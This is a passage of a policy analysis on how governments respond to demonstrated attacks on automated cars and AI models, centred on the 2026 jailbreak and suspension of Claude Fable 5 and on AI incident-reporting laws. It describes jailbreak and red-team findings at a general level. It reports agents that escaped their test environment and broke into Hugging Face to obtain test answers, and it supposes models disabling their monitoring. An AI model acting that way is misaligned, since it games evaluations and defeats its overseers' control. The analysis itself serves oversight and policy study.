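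Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN rules require manufacturers to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which the authority reviews. The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafters relied more on the safety case and on monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests. The European Union's existing rule for fully automated vehicles also requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

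A regulator could argue that a careful human driver still stops at a stop sign with stickers on it. The maker can reply that its system is safer overall, even if a rare sticker fools it. The outcome will depend largely on whether the authority expects the safety case to cover altered signs. Inside Global Tech reports that regulators will check whether makers have covered "reasonably foreseeable conditions", and a maker would struggle to call a published attack unforeseeable.

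Manufacturers must also report significant safety events after sale. The guidance on security reports currently covers compromised control units. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would extend it to "any cybersecurity threat identified" to a safety-relevant unit. Under that wording, a proof-of-concept attack could be reportable before anyone used it. But a sticker changes the unit's input without tampering with the unit, so a manufacturer could argue that it isn't a threat to the unit.

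The UN regulation leaves out driver assistance, so it does not cover the products that researchers have attacked so far. A separate UN rule governs systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. The text published by the European Union says that these systems "support – but do not replace" the driver, and Tesla gave essentially the same answer to the lane test in 2019.

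## Why did a jailbreak take Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026?

The US government acted on a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in less than a day, whereas no regulator is known to have ordered a carmaker to act because someone fooled a car's camera. On the evening of 11 June 2026, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards. The next afternoon, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone until 1 July.

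### Testing by agreement

Until then, the US and British governments had handled flaws in AI models by reporting them privately to developers that had agreed to testing. In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have taken over the computer systems the agent could access and impersonated the user on other sites.

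CAISI's testers at first thought nobody could exploit the two flaws. They then combined the flaws with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A company that relied on the testers' first impression might have left both flaws unfixed.

The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, policy enforcement and classifier training. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user for the same activity.

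Anthropic gave the US and UK governments early versions of its classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes flaws that the testers found before and after release. One was a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that attack.

The public knows about these repairs mainly from the companies that made them. The US standards agency NIST and the UK AI Security Institute confirmed the work but referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. Voluntary testing also gave the testers no right to a final check. The Decoder reports that the UK institute later found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying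 the final version.

### From launch to suspension and back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong restrictions on cybersecurity tasks, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release.

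| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon reports the jailbreak to officials |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 14 June | Security professionals publish an open letter against the order |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
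| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The 26 June exemption was narrow. Under the terms quoted by Tech Policy Press, it covered organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees but did not apply to Fable 5.

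### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

The administration says it made a reasonable request and Anthropic declined. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's "AI czar", gave this account on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports his claim that officials warned the company about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

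A White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) also said that officials had first checked the finding with the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, and felt they had "proof". According to officials, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

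A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. According to the source, the government's initial call gave no details and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), also citing an Anthropic source, puts that call at 1 p.m. on 12 June. But an administration official told Axios that the two sides had already talked for hours early that day.

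Both sides agree that Anthropic had not taken the models down when the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The officials say Amodei asked for time and information, which is closer to Anthropic's version than to Sacks's account of a flat refusal. If the Anthropic source is right about the call, 90 minutes was too short to reproduce a flaw that nobody had described. If the talks had started hours earlier, the company had a better chance to propose a brief pause, which is fairly easy with a hosted model.

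Whether the government agreed to the launch beforehand is also in dispute. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had known about the launch and had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

The jailbreak may not have been the only motive for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. The government had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but it gave the company and others a reason to suspect it.

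### How much did the jailbreak unlock?

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic described a much smaller problem, saying that the demonstration had identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It also said that the government had supplied only verbal evidence, although Anthropic had by then reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. The company objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

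In a comparison Anthropic later published, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. On this evidence, the jailbreak reached only the low-risk requests in Fable 5's safety margin.

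The company chose and ran these tests itself, so they are not independent, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. The officials quoted by Fox Business made a much larger claim and offered no test results to support it.

Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked for help that ordinary defenders need. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she considered the jailbreak easy to carry out but thought it could not "meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defence. Her involvement may have hurt Anthropic's case with the government. Kahn cites an Axios source who said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

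Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. It had more than 80 signatories on 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. It argued that defenders were losing a useful tool while adversaries kept improving theirs.

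The signatories also wrote that Mythos-class models were not "uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. This claim is harder to accept, because Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. Their case is stronger if limited to what Amazon's researchers obtained, which other models could match.

An official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other model passed the bar that Mythos had set. This suggests the best argument for the order. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from the abilities of Mythos 5, so even a small breach could be an early sign of a larger one. However, testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic, and none was known when the controls ended. Officials had grounds to investigate quickly, but the public evidence does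 not show that anyone had reached the dangerous abilities.

### Using an export licence as a safety order

The government did not publish its order, so lawyers at first had to guess at its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The department had used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

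Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export regulation lets the department require a licence where goods might reach certain countries' military intelligence services. The department had never used the first power, an expert told Reuters in a report carried by Dawn. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

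Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule fits an employee who handles a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy of the model. It fits poorly when a customer types a question and receives an answer, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

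Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

Commerce could reply that customers can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* counters with an analogy to ordinary software. People can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but export rules do not treat giving a foreign national the program inside the United States as a release of the code.

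Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that dangerous answers are controlled technology. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and did not identify any particular answers. The department therefore had a plausible claim to control the weights but a doubtful one to control most users' access. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

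Even with firm legal authority, the order would have lacked four things that a safety procedure needs:

- **Published reasons.** Lutnick mentioned the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Anthropic had to infer that the jailbreak was the cause.
- **A test of severity.** Nothing in the order distinguished a narrow jailbreak from a universal one. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale.
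- **A stated remedy.** The controls applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but not what repair would make one unnecessary. Fortune (2026) reports that officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns.
- **An appeal.** None of the published accounts mentions a way to contest the finding before an independent body, short of going to court.

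In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Just Security suggested that the department could have filled some of these gaps by publicly explaining what the threat was, what steps would end it and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. Some of that information might have helped attackers, but a public summary would not have to describe the attack method.

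Because the order was issued under export law, it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. They were not exempted until two weeks later. An order written to fix the flaw would have exempted the people working on the repair from the start.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that the few remaining answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. As with biology questions, the service passes blocked requests to a less capable model.

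CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view accurately, it weakens the claim that the original safeguards were reckless. The 99% figure covers one technique, and Anthropic gave no equivalent figure for variations on it.

The repair made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so nobody outside the company can weigh the added refusals against the benefit. Moussouris had predicted that a fix would weaken the model for defenders, and she was at least partly right. If weaker models could already do what the jailbreak allowed, the new classifier inconvenienced ordinary programmers while doing little to hinder attackers.

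The suspension did greater harm. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), although some organisations regained Mythos 5 earlier. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that some European politicians called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

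According to Sobhan, Lutnick cited commitments from Anthropic when he lifted the controls. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

These terms are broad. Sobhan's summary contains no deadline for fixing a flaw and no definition of a serious one, so the next dispute could be over the same questions. Lutnick's public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", so it is unclear whether the classifier or the wider promises mattered more. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends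 mixed signals* (2026) criticised the reversal as part of a "volatile" approach to controlling powerful AI.

Anthropic separately promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and share the fixes for independent testing. It is also setting up a round-the-clock team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports.

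### Why did GPT-5.6 Sol go on sale?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, to the general public in July, even though the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute had found before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

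Both companies consider universal jailbreaks more serious than narrow ones. OpenAI reasons that a real cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will struggle. By that reasoning, the British findings were more worrying than Amazon's.

There are reasons to treat the two models differently. The British testers had privileged access to GPT-5.6, including exact policy wording and live classifier results, and they reported their findings before the public could use it. Four private organisations also tested the model, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found. OpenAI also says that in its own tests GPT-5.6 could not complete an attack on a well-defended target without human help, so jailbreaking it might unlock less than jailbreaking Mythos 5.

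OpenAI had also accepted government limits in advance. In late June, at the administration's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote that this arrangement should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. Anthropic had also worked with the government before its launch, but it received an order because the disputed finding came after the launch.

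The capability argument could justify the difference, but outsiders have no agreed scale for checking it. Developers that want to avoid an order could simply conclude that they should get the administration's agreement before release. A person familiar with the Fable 5 order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

### Fable 5 and the Jeep

The table compares the suspension with the 2015 Jeep recall on the four questions that anyone designing a scheme for acting on demonstrated attacks has to answer.

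| Question | Jeep recall | Fable 5 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested the product and reported the flaw? | Two independent researchers, using a car that one of them owned | Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies its computing power |
| What triggered the government's action? | A report and a public demonstration of control over a moving car | A private report, which officials say the National Security Agency checked |
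| What did the maker have to do, and by when? | Notify owners, repair the cars free of charge and report progress each quarter | Obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access, with immediate effect |
| Who checked the fix? | NHTSA, with the help of an outside security evaluation | CAISI, according to Anthropic |

Miller and Valasek got a regulator's attention only after they used a laptop to attack a car and a magazine covered it. Kahn reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, could telephone the White House. An independent tester with the same finding would probably have sent it to Anthropic and waited for an answer.

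The government also had to prove less to stop Fable 5. If FCA US had contested a recall order, NHTSA would have had to prove its case in court, whereas the Commerce Department could impose its licence requirement at once and leave others to sue. That speed would help if criminals were already using a jailbreak to attack hospitals, but it makes a mistaken order more harmful.

Jeep owners kept driving while they waited for the repair, many for months, whereas Fable 5's users lost the whole product within hours and got it back already repaired. An order to withdraw a hosted model therefore leaves no unrepaired copies in use, but it also stops every harmless use. The nearest equivalent of Sprint's network block would have been a temporary block on cybersecurity requests, with the model still available for everything else.

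The public learned the terms of the Fable 5 order from a copy that Bloomberg obtained, and the conditions for lifting it from a letter that Reuters saw. NHTSA, by contrast, published the documents that opened and closed its Jeep inquiry.

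## What do AI laws require after a red-team finding?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the new US state laws set a fixed deadline for fixing a flaw that testers find in an AI model. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn before it hurts anyone. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require a report once harm has occurred. No US federal statute covers such findings, and the government used an export-control directive when it wanted Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

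The table shows what each law or proposal would require after a demonstration that has harmed nobody. The last three rows are proposals in Congress.

| Law or proposal | Trigger without harm | Duty | Deadline | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A finding that shows a systemic risk | Mitigate; restrict, withdraw or recall if the Commission requests it | None fixed | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
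| EU code of practice | A risk above the level the developer has set | Add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model | None fixed for repairs | Commission's AI Office | Voluntary |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Only a model's deception of its developer, and only if it shows a greater risk of catastrophe | Report | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Attorneys general in California and New York | California's in force, New York's from January 2027, Illinois's passed in 2026 |
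| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | None | None, because reviews are voluntary | None | None | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Loss of control, access to a model's weights, or deception as in the state laws | Report; stop or restrict the model if ordered | 72 hours for reports | Commerce Department and attorneys general | Bill, revised in November |
| MONITOR Act | A model that has not won approval | Hold back release | Before release | New Commerce regulator | Bill, announced 3 December |
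| SAFE AI Act | A model that fails federal safety standards | Meet the standards; hold back release if ordered | Before deployment | Commerce Department | Discussion draft |

### The EU's duty to mitigate

The AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to their own laws, but it regulates general-purpose models directly. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others. A risk can be systemic because of its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety or society, so the Commission does not have to wait until someone is harmed.

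Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, including red-teaming. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. If a tester found a universal jailbreak that got a model to help design a biological weapon, the developer would struggle to argue that this was not a systemic risk, so it would have to act. It could retrain the model, add a classifier or limit access, and it would have no fixed deadline. A jailbreak that produced one offensive joke would not create this duty, because it would not pose a systemic risk.

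The duty to report is narrower. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An incident is serious only if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A tester's jailbreak leads to none of these, so a developer may have to reduce a risk without having to report it, as under the Cyber Resilience Act.

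### How the Commission can order a withdrawal

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and reasons, and the AI Office then decides whether to investigate. A researcher outside the panel would have to persuade the panel or the AI Office to take up a finding.

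Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model for this purpose, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigation. Under the same article, it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate.

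A developer that does not comply with a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before a request is made, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments legally binding. The developer also has a right to be given reasons and normally to a hearing.

The European procedure is much fairer to developers than the order against Fable 5, which came with no published reasons and no stated remedy. It would also be slower. An alert, an evaluation and a dialogue could take months, which would be too long if criminals were already using a jailbreak. On Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak, the finding would probably not have met the "serious and substantiated" standard.

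### What the Commission can enforce now

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's enforcement powers by a year. Developers of models on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as AI in regulated products.

Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Signatories decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, they must add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall it. The code also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

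Under the code, a finding therefore leads to a repair only if it pushes the risk above a threshold that the developer set. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on having developers publish safety frameworks and implement them. This approach suits a fast-changing field but gives developers a good deal of control over their own obligations.

### "Critical safety incident" in three states

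California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The three laws define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The key words in the table come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Incident | Key words | Needs actual harm? |
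|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them | "results in death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| A catastrophe happens | "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | "causing death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |

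A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under these definitions, a developer whose model weights were stolen would not have to report the theft under the first category until somebody was hurt, however capable the model.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it hardly ever fits a jailbreak, because the user is deceiving the model. The category also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a red team tests whether a model will secretly disable its monitoring, and the model does so, the developer does not have to report it.

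The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form. This exclusion resembles the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for open models.

New York requires a developer to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. California allows 15 days. Both states require the developer to warn the relevant authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

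New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations has a duty to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face these penalties.

### A promise the developer makes to itself

The New York law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards in response, but it does not order a developer to repair a particular flaw. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to publish or follow its framework.

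If a developer promises in its framework to suspend a model after a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, a red-team finding could create an enforceable duty to withdraw the model. A promise only to "review" such findings would require no more than a review. The law therefore gives cautious companies some reason to keep their promises vague. A company can also change its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Carmakers have similar freedom under UN Regulation 155, but an authority has to audit their process first.

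A finding can also limit what the company can tell the public. New York prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knew of a working universal jailbreak for weapons could hardly keep claiming in good faith that its safeguards were reliable.

IAPP's *A view from DC* says third-party audits are the main difference between Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws. An auditor can find out whether a developer responded to its own red team's findings, which an incident report would not show.

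### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report this.

Three of the four categories do not apply because nobody was killed or injured and the financial damage was limited. The fourth is deception, which a developer has to report only if every part of the definition is met.

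The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may just have used every means available, and the public accounts do not establish whether they tried to hide what they did. The exclusion for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI, because it was testing whether the agents could hack in a controlled environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

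They considered the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest to meet. They reasoned that autonomous hacking makes a disaster more possible, but so do most improvements in AI, and this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

The case for reporting the breach is stronger than they allow. New York's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The breach had both features and fell short only in scale. A prosecutor could argue that it showed a greater risk of the same thing happening on a larger scale, though a company's lawyers could reasonably disagree.

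That uncertainty is a defect in the law. A regulator often needs a report to work out whether a model was deceptive or how dangerous its behaviour was, yet these laws make the developer determine both before it has to report. OpenAI published a summary voluntarily. Even a compulsory report would not have had to explain how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape, or whether there had been earlier warning signs.

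In Europe, the answer would have been clearer only under the code of practice. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident depends on serious harm, as most of the state categories do, but the code has a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model. It is less certain how that deadline applies to an unreleased model, and the breach happened shortly before the Commission could enforce any of these rules.

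### From voluntary reviews to a power to stop a model

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The order created no duty to report or repair flaws, so a reviewer that found one would have to persuade the developer to fix it.

In practice the government has gone further than the order. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the administration's current approach as de facto approval before release. They also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That deadline does not set a date for fixing the problems the auditors find.

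Congress has moved quickly in the same direction with the FRONTIER Act, which began on 4 June as part of a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Its definition of an incident did not require actual harm but left out deception of the developer, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out.

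The sponsors introduced a separate, narrower bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the four state categories but removes the words about death and injury from two of them, so developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control, within 72 hours. A developer that failed to report could owe up to $1 million a day.

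The breach would probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the phrase. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, cited the escape in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But an ordinary jailbreak would not be reportable, because the developer keeps control of the model while a user misuses it.

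Jailbreaks would be covered by a different requirement. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report any serious weakness to the developer and the government at least every six months and recommend corrective action. The July text leaves the "circumstances mandating corrective action" to later regulations, and that phrase may refer only to failings by the verifiers. If a developer fails to carry out an adequate remedy, the verifier can keep its licence by showing that it recommended one.

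Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model, initially for 45 days, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. No one would have to be hurt first, but the risk would have to be on the same scale as in the state laws, so a narrow jailbreak would not qualify.

Two weaknesses in the July text could limit all of this. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law. The bill also dropped the June draft's $100 million a year and special hiring powers for the agency that would implement it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Without engineers, the agency could receive reports but would have trouble judging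 them.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues report that it sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws, and that Obernolte has not formally joined it. Without that override, developers could face state and federal duties at once.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require advanced models to be licensed, and approved before release. Independent organisations would test them, as under the FRONTIER Act. A red-team finding would have the most force before launch, when the regulator could refuse approval, much as a European authority can refuse to approve a car.

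The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally, so it would cover models like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face breach. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face might have had a claim.

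The SAFE proposal has also changed form quickly. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a discussion draft by 4 December. The draft would give the Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, Fable 5 was suspended three days after launch. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem.

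A more modest bill, H.R. 9333, deals with AI flaws directly. In a June text from the House Science Committee (2026), it would have NIST support voluntary reporting and tracking of these flaws. Testers and developers would have a shared system, but the bill would not require anyone to fix the flaws recorded in it.

### The case for waiting until someone is hurt

Legislators had reasons for writing narrow reporting triggers. Writing reports takes time from engineers who could be fixing the flaw, and capable testers often find jailbreaks, as the British tests of GPT-5.6 showed. If developers had to report every successful red-team attack, the office in New York might miss the serious cases among hundreds of minor ones.

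Arnold and Llerena reply that a broader trigger would add little work because the existing reports are so brief. They would keep narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures, let developers send a simple notice first and the details later, and collect less urgent findings in periodic reports. They also want regulators to be able to adjust the categories as they learn which events matter. A broader trigger could still produce too many reports, but a severity threshold would deal with that without making the regulator wait for an injury.

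Confidentiality matters more for red-team findings than for accidents. A report of an unrepaired jailbreak could help an attacker and might reveal trade secrets. New York exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. It also lets the office pass reports to other agencies. Arnold and Llerena criticise some states for restricting such sharing, because a state office may have no power to act on a national security risk. Withholding a report from the public can be justified while the flaw is unrepaired, but the report is nearly useless if it doesn't reach the people who could help contain the flaw.

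The objection that reporting discourages testing is harder to answer. If a duty begins when a developer finds a flaw, the developer can avoid it by not looking. A careless company that reported nothing would then look safer than a rival that tested thoroughly and sent the regulator a long list of problems.

Arnold and Llerena would require a minimum standard of testing, so that skipping a test would be a breach. They would also let companies report some findings anonymously or in aggregate. Article 55 of the AI Act already requires adversarial testing. Outside auditors reduce the problem further, because the developer does not fully control what they find. The objection is therefore strongest against a law that requires reports but leaves the testing to the developer, which is close to New York's approach.

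When disclosure is voluntary, companies have a similar incentive to stay silent. After OpenAI published its summary of the Hugging Face breach, outside experts, competitors' staff and some of its own employees publicly examined it and asked for more detail. A company that had kept such an escape to itself would have avoided those questions.

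## What should trigger a duty to fix an AI model?

A duty to fix an AI model should begin once an independent body has reproduced a reported flaw and judged it serious, even if no one has yet exploited it in a real attack. No AI law yet sets a deadline on that basis. Rules for US government computers, US medical devices and digital products in Europe do set deadlines for dealing with flaws, but they differ on whether demonstrating a flaw is enough to trigger a deadline.

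### Deadlines for US federal agencies

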